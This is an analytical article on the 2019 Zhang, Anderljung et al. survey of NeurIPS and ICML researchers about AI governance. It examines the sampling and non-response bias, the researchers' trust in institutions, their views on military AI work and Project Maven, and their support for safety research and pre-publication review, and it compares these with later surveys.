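# The 2019 Survey of Machine Learning Researchers on AI Ethics and Governance (Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn, Dreksler, Horowitz and Dafoe)

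## How the survey was carried out and whom it represents

In September and October 2019, 524 machine learning researchers answered a questionnaire on how society should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The researchers rated the institutions that might shape AI and gave their views on military work, safety research, and whether laboratories should discuss the ethics of risky work before publishing it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported the answers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The paper has six authors: Baobao Zhang of Cornell University; Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz of Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania; and Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for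 the Governance of AI in Oxford.

Most earlier surveys of machine learning researchers had asked for forecasts, such as the year when machines would outperform people at nearly every task. Zhang and colleagues wanted their opinions on governance because people close to a technology can notice its risks early, devise technical remedies and choose their employers. They can also organise, as in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department computer vision project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

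Zhang and colleagues describe these researchers as an emerging "epistemic community". Political scientists use the term for a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy, usually on matters that governments cannot judge unaided. The paper cites as precedents the specialists who helped build the norms for nuclear arms control and for phasing out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the usual definition, members also share convictions about what ought to be done. The survey could show, among other things, whether machine learning researchers share any.

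### The sample and the people who paid for it

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a list of conference authors is a reasonable list of the field's active scientists. Zhang and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2018 at either of the two largest general conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They copied this approach from a survey that Katja Grace and four colleagues, including Zhang and Dafoe, ran between 3 May and 28 June 2016 and published in 2018. Grace's team asked authors from the 2015 meetings of the same conferences mainly for forecasts, and 352 responded. Zhang and colleagues also wrote to those respondents.

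The survey team emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery, so the expected reward was $25 for a survey that took a median of 17.4 minutes.

The published response figures differ slightly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the respondents' predictions, attributes all 524 responses to the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences, a rate of 20%. It lists separately 84 replies from 352 people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, which brings the total to 608 replies from 3,004 people. The 2021 paper includes the 2016 participants in the 524. On either count, between a sixth and a fifth of the people contacted took part. The forecasting paper also reports that a technical error left some questions out of the survey for part of the sample.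 The team sent out a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020, so some of the "2019" answers may have been given about five months later than the rest.

A second companion paper, *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), used the same survey to study where researchers would like to live, and it also reports where they lived at the time. Respondents lived in 27 countries, including 209 in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, 25 in France and 21 in China; residence was unknown for 72. US residents were nearly half of those whose country is known, and residents of China were under 5%. The answers about Chinese institutions therefore come mostly from people who live outside China. Some of them grew up there, and 39% of all respondents took their first degree in Asia.

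The team registered its analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before starting the analysis. This makes it harder for researchers to look at the data first and then pick the analysis with the most striking result. Funding came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the foundation Open Philanthropy (through a grant to Oxford), the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Defense Department funds social science. The Defense Department therefore helped pay for a survey that asked researchers, among other things, whether they would work for the military. The team declared no competing interests, and the low marks respondents gave to armed forces give little sign that the questionnaire was designed to favour the sponsor.

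*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) provides a comparison with the general public. For that survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults in 2018 and supplied weights, which count some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the adult population. Both groups rated the same 13 governance problems, such as data privacy and the safety of autonomous vehicles. The questions on institutions are less comparable. Members of the public said how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI, or to manage its development, in the public's interest. Researchers said how much they would trust each body if it were already in a position to shape advanced AI strongly. The two surveys were also a year apart, and the researchers' answers were not weighted to represent their profession. A large gap between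 the groups can still be meaningful despite these differences, but a gap of a tenth of a point means little.

### How many people answered each question

The abstract reports 524 respondents, but no single result is based on all of them. Each respondent saw only a random selection of items from most of the lists, which kept the questionnaire short.

| Subject | What each person saw | Number of answers |
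|---|---|---|
| Trust in institutions | 5 from a long list | 99 to 134 per institution |
| Importance of governance problems | 5 of 13 | 147 to 179 per problem |
| Military uses of AI | 2 of 3 | 306 on lethal autonomous weapons, 289 on surveillance, 281 on logistics |
| Openness about parts of research | 3 of 7 | 143 to 174 per part |
| Priority of safety research | one question | 284 |
| Pre-publication review | one question | 373 |

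The US and Chinese militaries received even fewer ratings, 60 and 66 respectively, because only people doing research in one of those two countries could be asked about them. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the questions on safety and pre-publication review, which were not drawn from a list, also went to only part of the sample.

Random selection of this kind doesn't bias the averages, because the people who rated Google, for example, are a random sample of all respondents. But it does make the averages less precise. Of the 284 people asked about safety research, 193 (68%) wanted it to have higher priority than it had. The standard error of a proportion p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.68 × 0.32/284), or about 0.028. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 5.4 percentage points. The confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the sample given chance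 variation in who was in it, is therefore about 63% to 73%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the majority, but it could easily explain a difference as small as that between 68% and 65%.

The same calculation applies to the trust scores, which run from 0 to 3. Their standard errors are mostly between 0.05 and 0.09, giving each average a margin of error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the order of neighbouring institutions in the ranking is often due to chance. These margins may be slightly too narrow, because Zhang et al. replaced "don't know" and missing answers with the overall mean when calculating averages. This common method leaves the average unchanged but makes opinions look less varied.

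### Who answered and who did not

These margins assume that the respondents are a random sample of the people contacted. But the respondents chose to take part, and about five in six of the people contacted did not. If people who respond to a survey hold different views from those who don't, the results have non-response bias, which a larger sample would not correct.

To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, Zhang and colleagues collected public information on all the respondents and a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Respondents were generally more junior, with a mean h-index of 14.4, against 19.7 for non-respondents. (A researcher has an h-index of 14 when 14 of her papers have at least 14 citations each, so it reflects both output and influence.) One third of respondents were doctoral students, against 20% of non-respondents, and 80% worked in academia, against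 68%. Similar shares worked in industry (35% of respondents and 36% of non-respondents), and some people worked in both. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents, reflecting a mostly male field.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that they "do not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias", although their own statistical test found that response was related to background. They used 18 background variables together to predict who had replied, and the hypothesis of no relationship was rejected at p < 0.001. Researchers with a lower h-index were more likely to reply, as were those working in academia. The conclusion is still defensible because the relationship was fairly weak. By the standard formula, the test result implies that background accounted for only about 7% of the variation in who replied. Whether that is "concerning" is a matter of judgement. When Zhang, Anderljung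 and colleagues (2022) summarised the study a year later in an extended abstract of *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they kept the findings about h-index and academia but omitted the conclusion that the bias was not concerning.

The skew towards academics probably had little effect on the results by itself. On autonomous weapons, for example, respondents in academia and industry gave nearly identical average answers, so a sample with fewer academics would have produced much the same figure. The more serious problem is that researchers' attitudes to the subject may have affected whether they responded, which comparing their backgrounds can't reveal. Two doctoral students could have the same university, supervisor and h-index, but one worries about the misuse of AI and spends 17 minutes on the survey, while the other thinks the subject a distraction and ignores the email.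 Both would have the same values for every variable in the paper's comparison. A sample could therefore match the profession perfectly on age, sex, country and citations and still consist largely of people who worry about the misuse of AI.

If the 68% support for giving safety research more priority holds for all respondents, who are 17% of those contacted, support among non-respondents would have to fall to about 46% for the majority among everyone contacted to disappear. That 22-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would be large, but it cannot be ruled out because nobody knows what the non-respondents think.

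Similar surveys have faced the same criticism more often, and their makers have answered it at more length. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the successors to the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest one it has published so far, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. Critics suspect that people worried about human extinction are the most eager to take part. Grace replied on 31 October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few recipients could have decided whether to take part based on their views about risk. Most respondents received $50. About 15% of those contacted took part, and 95% of the people who answered one question reached the last page, so few can have quit in annoyance. Finally, respondents who had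 given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group, 5%. Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

Only part of this defence carries over to 2019. The response rate was similar and the reward smaller. Of the 524 respondents, 430 rated the governance problems, and the authors do not say whether the rest had dropped out or had never seen the question. Their appendix reproduces the questions but not the invitation email, so readers cannot check whether it named ethics or governance as the topic. If it did, or if it carried the name of the Centre for the Governance of AI, people who care about governance had a reason to open it. Anderljung raised a similar concern about AI Impacts'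 2022 survey. In the forum thread *2022 AI expert survey results*, in August of that year, he asked whether the prominent logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI, had caused self-selection. According to AI Impacts, invitations with different logos drew similar response rates, though Grace admits this was not a careful experiment. Even equal rates would not rule out self-selection, because different logos can attract different kinds of people in equal numbers.

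The 2019 data include a similar check on respondents who had thought little about the subject. Zhang and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with AI safety research, on a scale from 0 to 4, and how much priority it should have, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Each additional point of familiarity was associated with only 0.1 points more support. On that estimate, someone who had never heard of the field would score about 0.7, compared with an average of 0.9. Having too many safety specialists in the sample can therefore explain little of the support for safety research. It could explain more of the support for pre-publication review, which rose clearly with familiarity.

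Some biases in the sample would remain even if everyone invited had responded. It leaves out researchers who seldom publish at NeurIPS or ICML, especially those in industry who build products. Zhang et al. add that it may also favour theory over application and machine learning over other approaches to AI.

Other scholars cannot easily check how much the findings depend on who responded. The authors had promised respondents privacy and told their ethics boards that they would not share individual answers, since the profession is so small that a country, an employer and a citation count may be enough to identify someone. They instead published breakdowns by region, country of first degree and type of workplace. Outsiders can use these tables to adjust a result for one characteristic at a time, but they cannot reweight the sample for seniority, workplace and country together.

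## Trust in institutions and opposition to military work

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that various organisations were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate how much they trusted each one to act in the public's best interests. The scale was 0 (no trust at all), 1 ("not too much"), 2 ("a fair amount") and 3 ("a great deal"). Because respondents were told to assume each organisation had this power, they were mainly judging its intentions. The table shows the average ratings, with comparable figures from the 2018 survey of the US public where they exist.

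| Institution | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research body similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
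| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military (US-based researchers only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

The bodies at the top of the list build little AI. The one similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was hypothetical, so it had no record that could count against it. The survey's example of a scientific association was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, so respondents were to some extent rating their own colleagues. The Partnership on AI is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

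The paper's abstract describes trust in most Western technology companies as "moderate". The four best-rated companies scored between 1.35 and 1.50, roughly halfway between "not too much" and "a fair amount", while Apple scored 1.05, just above "not too much". The order of the top four is uncertain because OpenAI's lead of 0.15 over Google is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.2. The EU's lead over the UN is more certain (p = 0.010).

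Researchers trusted armed forces less than civilian governments. Those working outside the United States gave their own government an average trust score of 1.33, about the same as Google's, and their own military 0.83. Those in the United States gave their government 1.11 and its military 0.73.

### Researchers and the American public

The American public trusted the military most, level with university researchers. Its rating of the military, 1.56, was 0.83 points higher than that of US-based researchers. The margin of error on that gap is about 0.2, even though only 56 researchers rated the US military. Foreign researchers working in America might explain part of the gap. But the 17 raters who took their first degree in the United States gave the military an average of only 0.92, and the upper end of the margin of error, about 1.3, is still below the public's rating.

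The two groups differ in the other direction on the UN, by 0.68 points. Researchers' average ratings also vary much more, from 0.38 to 2.12 in the table, compared with 0.78 to 1.56 for the public. Many members of the public may have had no firm opinion about how institutions such as the Partnership on AI would behave.

Some of these gaps could come from the difference in wording. The public rated their confidence in the military to *develop* AI and in the UN to *manage* it, while the question for researchers assumed that the UN already had influence. Someone who thinks the UN is well-meaning but ineffectual could therefore report low confidence on the public's question and high trust on the researchers' question.

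The public survey asked about several companies using both "develop" and "manage". The answers differed by at most 0.16 points, for Microsoft, so the choice of verb alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 0.7 or 0.8. There is no similar check on "trust" against "confidence". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that "trust" could refer to anything from a system's technical reliability to faith in the institutions behind it.

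The time between the two surveys matters most for OpenAI. It was a non-profit when the public was surveyed in June 2018, and the questionnaire used it as an example of one. In March 2019, six months before the researchers answered, it announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company. The military's high score is probably due in part to its general standing. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 poll in which 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's interest. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 49% of US adults had that much confidence in it to develop AI.

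### Researchers educated in China and in the United States

Chinese institutions received low average ratings, but researchers who took their first degree in China rated them far higher than those who took it in the United States. The next table shows the difference, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Institution | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1.59 (17) | 0.54 (23) |
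| Alibaba | 1.31 (18) | 0.41 (32) |
| Baidu | 1.00 (19) | 0.44 (32) |
| Chinese government | 1.30 (14) | 0.14 (27) |
| US government | 1.00 (19) | 1.08 (23) |
| European Union | 2.06 (16) | 1.64 (25) |

Because the groups are small, each average in the China column has a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.4 points. The 1.05-point gap in trust in Tencent is too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear whether the China-educated group really trusted Tencent more than Alibaba. Researchers who stayed in China may also have different views.

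Researchers educated in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those educated in the US did (for Western companies, 1.56 against 1.16). They trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, though by a smaller margin than the US-educated group. Part of the difference between the groups is therefore that researchers educated in China trusted technology companies more in general.

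National loyalty seems to be stronger among the wider public. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. According to the summary of a May 2025 talk, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), the question was about trust to lead the global governance of AI. In 2019 both US-educated and China-educated researchers trusted the EU much more than either national government. The US-educated researchers shared the public's deep distrust of the rival government, but the China-educated researchers hardly did, rating the Chinese government only 0.3 points above the American one, a difference that could easily be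 due to chance.

The surveys were about six years apart and asked different questions, so these results don't show whether researchers have become more or less nationalistic than their compatriots. Li found that people who favour international cooperation trust all the actors more, including the rival state. Researchers work in an international field, and many have studied or worked abroad, so they may well resemble that part of the public.

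### Thirteen problems, twelve of them important

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how important it was for technology companies and governments to carefully manage 13 problems over the next ten years. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers rated almost all of them near 2.5. Bias in criminal justice came first (2.59), followed by the safety of autonomous vehicles (2.58), critical failures of AI systems (2.57), data privacy (2.55) and surveillance (2.53). Unemployment caused by automation (2.27) and bias in hiring (2.18) scored somewhat lower. Because respondents could rate every problem very important, the ratings are weak evidence of which ones they would put first if money or attention were short.

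The exception was "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI", which researchers rated 1.77 and the public 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrasing may be responsible, because researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. This is plausible, but the same researchers gave 2.47 to developing treaties against the misuse of autonomous weapons, another problem that only rival governments can solve. The weapons item may have scored higher because it named a remedy.

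The public may also have been responding to something more alarming, since *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* labels the corresponding item "U.S.-China arms race". The description of at least one other problem, critical system failures, also differed a good deal between the surveys. The public read about accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity or more, while researchers read about a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash. Researchers' slightly higher rating of this problem therefore means very little.

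### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

Respondents gave armed forces low marks but, on average, supported some military work. Zhang and colleagues asked whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country working on lethal autonomous weapons for its military, surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies, or algorithms to improve its military's storage and transport. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3 for weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for storage and transport.

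Respondents who opposed an application then received a second question about what they would do if their own organisation decided to research it. They could choose several actions. The percentages below are shares of everyone who received the first question about that application.

| Answer | Autonomous weapons (306 people) | Surveillance (289) | Logistics (281) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
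| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Somewhat or strongly support | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Would avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Would sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Would resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Would join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Would speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Would speak out anonymously | 25% | 13% | 4% |

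Of the 225 opponents of autonomous weapons who saw the second question, 42%, or about 95 people, chose "resign or threaten to resign from your job". Those 95 are 31% of the 306 people who received the first question. The 31% figure assumes that none of the other 81 would have resigned or threatened to, which is reasonable, since they had not objected to the work.

More seriously, the option combined threatening to resign with actually resigning. A threat carries little risk and can be withdrawn, while resigning can mean losing a salary or a visa, and the answers do not show how many people had each in mind. More opponents chose this option (42%) than said they would join a public protest (40%) or speak out publicly (34%). If all of them had meant actual resignation, the riskiest act on the list would have been more popular than several safer ones. Many were probably thinking of the threat,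 though some may have preferred leaving quietly to objecting in public.

Most respondents were also unlikely to face this decision. Most worked in academia, where "your organisation" would usually have meant a university, and many were doctoral students, who may not have had an ordinary job to resign from. Their answers are stated intentions about a hypothetical decision, so they are better evidence of how strongly people objected than of how many would have left.

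Average support for the three applications followed the same order among researchers educated in the United States, China and Europe, but the level of support varied. Researchers educated in Europe opposed autonomous weapons most strongly (−1.46) and those educated in China least strongly (−0.89). Those educated in China also slightly favoured surveillance work on average (0.21). Respondents in industry opposed surveillance work more than academics did (−0.54 against −0.19).

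### Project Maven

The respondents had a recent example of such a conflict in the Google employees' petition against Project Maven. The Defense Department had set up the project in 2017 to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images, and had given Google an 18-month contract. The employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They feared that the military would use the software to choose targets. Some staged a walkout and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and announced that it would not support the use of AI in weapons.

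Protest did not always have this effect. Also in 2018, some Microsoft employees called on the company to drop its bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft kept its bid in and won the contract in October 2019.

Zhang and colleagues described the dispute over Google's Maven contract to 453 respondents and asked whether they supported the company's decision not to renew it. Of the 453, 59% supported the decision, including 38% who supported it strongly, while 9% opposed it and 23% were neutral. The description mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have raised support a little. Respondents who objected more to work on autonomous weapons were also more likely to support the decision.

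Maven was image-analysis software, not an autonomous weapon as the survey defined the term. It was closer to the surveillance item, and only 41% opposed work on that. Google's withdrawal may have won more support because the images could guide air strikes, or because respondents sympathised with employees who had stood up to their managers. Respondents could give their reasons in an optional text box, but the paper does not include those responses.

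### A survey of AI professionals on Pentagon work

The 2019 survey could not settle whether the Maven protesters spoke for their industry, because its respondents were mostly academics. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) put the question to people with AI skills who worked for US companies. Both phrases in the title come from respondents, who gave them as the best reasons for and against working on a Pentagon contract. Between March and May 2020, the researchers, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 people in six American cities whom they had found through LinkedIn. They received 160 responses (4%).

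Respondents were much more favorable to military work than the Maven dispute would suggest. According to CSET, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 39% felt neutral and 24% felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance of "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems", as Catherine Aiken put it in Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). In free-text answers about the best reason to refuse, 59% mentioned the fear of doing harm.

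Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they described one of five imaginary contracts, chosen at random, to each participant and asked whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people asked about predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing. Of the 19 asked about augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in combat, 42% (eight people) were willing, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was still statistically significant, and it also appeared when the contracts involved America's allies.

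In both surveys, the purpose of military work mattered a great deal to the people who might do it. Respondents to the two surveys also ranked institutions similarly by trust. The company employees most trusted universities and their own employers, again institutions they knew from the inside. They rated the EU and intergovernmental organisations above US technology companies, the US government and the US military, and put the Chinese government last.

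The two surveys differ on how much resistance the military should expect. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least popular responses in the CSET survey, even for the battlefield projects, while 31% chose it in the 2019 survey for autonomous weapons. Much of this gap is probably due to the the type of work described, since a headset for soldiers is very different from a machine that selects and fires on targets by itself. When the 2019 survey asked about logistics, only 2% said they would resign or threaten to. The samples also differed, as 81% of the company employees in the CSET survey who reported their citizenship were American, and just over half had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts.

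A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, did ask about machines that kill without supervision. RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. They worked for large technology companies or defence contractors, or were alumni of leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. This is close to the 74% who opposed work on autonomous weapons in 2019. However, only 1.1% of the engineers RAND contacted replied, and a person can feel uncomfortable about a weapon without objecting to colleagues who build it.

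## Support for safety research and for review before publication

Researchers can influence how governments and companies use AI by refusing to work on a project. Zhang and colleagues also asked about two other ways that are part of everyday research, making AI systems safer and discussing the possible harm of a piece of work before publishing it.

The survey described AI safety research as "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, and gave three examples. The first was making algorithms interpretable, so that people can understand how a system reaches its answers. The second was making a system robust to adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool it, and to distributional shift, which occurs when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. The third was trying to ensure that a system's behaviour matches what its operator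 really wanted.

Much ordinary machine learning research fits this description. Someone who studies why a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision software misread it is doing safety research in this sense, even if she has never worried about superhuman machines. This broad definition helps explain why 15% of the 284 respondents said they were very familiar with the field. The questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example of being very familiar. Another 3% said they were not familiar with the field at all.

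Respondents then said how much priority the technology industry, universities and governments should give safety research, compared with what it had at the time. Of the respondents, 38% wanted more priority, 30% wanted much more, 24% wanted about the same, 5% wanted less or much less, and 3% did not know. Men scored about half a point lower than other respondents on the five-point scale, after adjustment for workplace and country. But nearly all respondents were men, so the overall result largely reflects their views.

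### Whether support had grown since 2016

In the 2016 survey, 49% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues write that the results "demonstrate significant growth", but add that the different definitions in the two surveys may have caused the difference, which means the results do not demonstrate growth.

Zhang and colleagues gave the 2016 figure as 47% in a May 2021 preprint and changed it to 49% for the journal. The correction makes little difference, because only 167 people answered the question in 2016, and the margin of error on their answer is nearly 8 percentage points. The 19-point rise has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it with either figure, and the change of definition is a more plausible one.

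| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety research | Work whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI, beyond what comes from making AI more capable | Work that makes AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions |
| Examples | Interpretability for the sake of safety rather than capability; long-term existential risks; formal verification of AI; policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI | Interpretability; robustness to distributional shift and adversarial inputs; matching behaviour to the operator's true intentions |
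| Who would give it priority | Society | For instance, the technology industry, the academic field and governments |

(Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparably permanent. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.)

Zhang and colleagues revised the definition of safety research after consulting researchers who worked on safety. Under the 2016 wording, research counted only if reducing risk was its main purpose. The 2019 wording dropped that condition, along with the example of existential risk, which sceptics may have disliked. Nearly everyone in the field wants robust and trustworthy systems, so the new definition probably attracted more support, though how much more is hard to guess. Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the 2016 survey. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016),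 the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task within 40 years, but the median was 90 years when the question was about every occupation.

AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition when it repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. It also kept the four examples, although half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth, about bias in AI. Grace and colleagues report that this addition did not affect the answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists the 2016 and 2022 answers side by side, and the table adds the 2019 answers.

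| Priority for safety research | 2016 (167 people) | 2019, new definition (284) | 2022, 2016 definition (263) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% |

The share who wanted more or much more was 69% in 2022 by AI Impacts' count, or 68% in the journal article by Grace and colleagues. In 2023 it was 70% of 1,329 people. Support rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022 with no change in the definition. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may pursue exactly the goal people give it, with results they never wanted. About two thirds of respondents considered this at least a moderately important problem in 2016, and 82% did in 2022.

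This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't show that support had already risen by 2019. Suppose that only 58% would have wanted more safety research in 2019 if they had read the old definition. The new definition would then have added ten points, and real support would have grown by ten points before 2022. The totals fit this explanation and an early rise followed by a plateau equally well. The early rise is the simpler explanation, because the other requires the effect of the wording in 2019 to match the later growth by coincidence.

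The new definition seems to have reduced opposition to safety research. The share of respondents who wanted less of it was 13% in 2016, 5% in 2019 and 11% in 2022, when respondents again saw the old definition. A survey that gave each definition to a random half of its respondents could measure the effect properly.

It is also unclear whether individual researchers changed their minds. The 2022 survey went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, many of whom had probably not published there in 2015, so newcomers with different views could have produced some of the rise. To separate the two explanations, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, but its report on the 2022 survey gives no results for that group.

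All these questions measured support relative to the current priority of safety research, which kept changing. A researcher who wanted a fixed amount of safety research would have moved from "more" to "about the same" as the field grew. Stable support at nearly 70% may therefore mean that researchers wanted increasing amounts of safety research, or that they believed work on making AI more capable was growing even faster. The share who wanted more safety research hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI came out in that time.

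### Safety research and the fear of extinction

Many people associate AI safety with the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. A later survey suggests that this is seldom what worries researchers most. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team, from University College London, ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. It analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number of people emailed. (The published response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey.)

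Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 topics, with up to three topics per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in only 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues present this figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise the 2023 AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, because that gave respondents no other way to describe the risks. The criticism is fair as a point about priorities, since someone can give extinction a probability of 5%, the median answer in 2023, and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But asking only for a person's worst worry is also limited,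 because it leaves out their second and third.

The 3% is compatible with the 68% who wanted more safety research in 2019, mainly because the 2019 definition covered much more than extinction. It also covered several other topics in O'Donovan's list. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, came up in 4.0% of answers. Performance, which includes false answers and poor robustness, also came up in 4.0%, and the difficulty of seeing how a "black box" system works came up in 3.8%. Together these topics account for as much as 11.8% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. In addition, a researcher whose chief worry is unemployment can still want more research on why models fail.

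The 2019 answers show a similar pattern. Respondents rated 13 governance problems, and making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth, with 2.35 out of 3. The safety of autonomous vehicles came second. Respondents apparently cared most about safety when a particular machine could hurt someone.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey shows even more clearly that support for safety research in general can exceed support for one part of it. In that survey, 69% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, but only 27% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. The 2019 result therefore does not show that two thirds of researchers feared losing control of AI.

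### An hour's discussion before publication

Publishing research can help someone cause harm. Zhang and colleagues asked 373 respondents whether companies, governments and universities that do machine learning research should practise "pre-publication review", taking into account drawbacks such as the time it would take researchers. The survey defined this review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that "has some chance of adverse impacts". The lead and senior authors must take part, the discussion must last at least an hour, and it must be able to affect what happens next, for example by keeping parts of the research unpublished.

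| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6% |

The paper gives total support as 59%, which is the sum of the rounded shares, but 223 of 373 is closer to 60%. The margin of error is 5 points, so a majority of the people who would answer such a survey almost certainly agreed.

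The abstract reports that "a strong majority" wanted safety research prioritized and work reviewed before publication, but the phrase fits only the first result. Supporters of prioritizing safety research outnumbered opponents by 13 to 1. For review, the ratio was less than 2 to 1, and most supporters agreed only "somewhat". The phrase appears in both the 2021 preprint and the journal version. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 extended abstract is better to quote because it separates the two findings, reporting "a strong majority" for safety research and only "a majority" for review.

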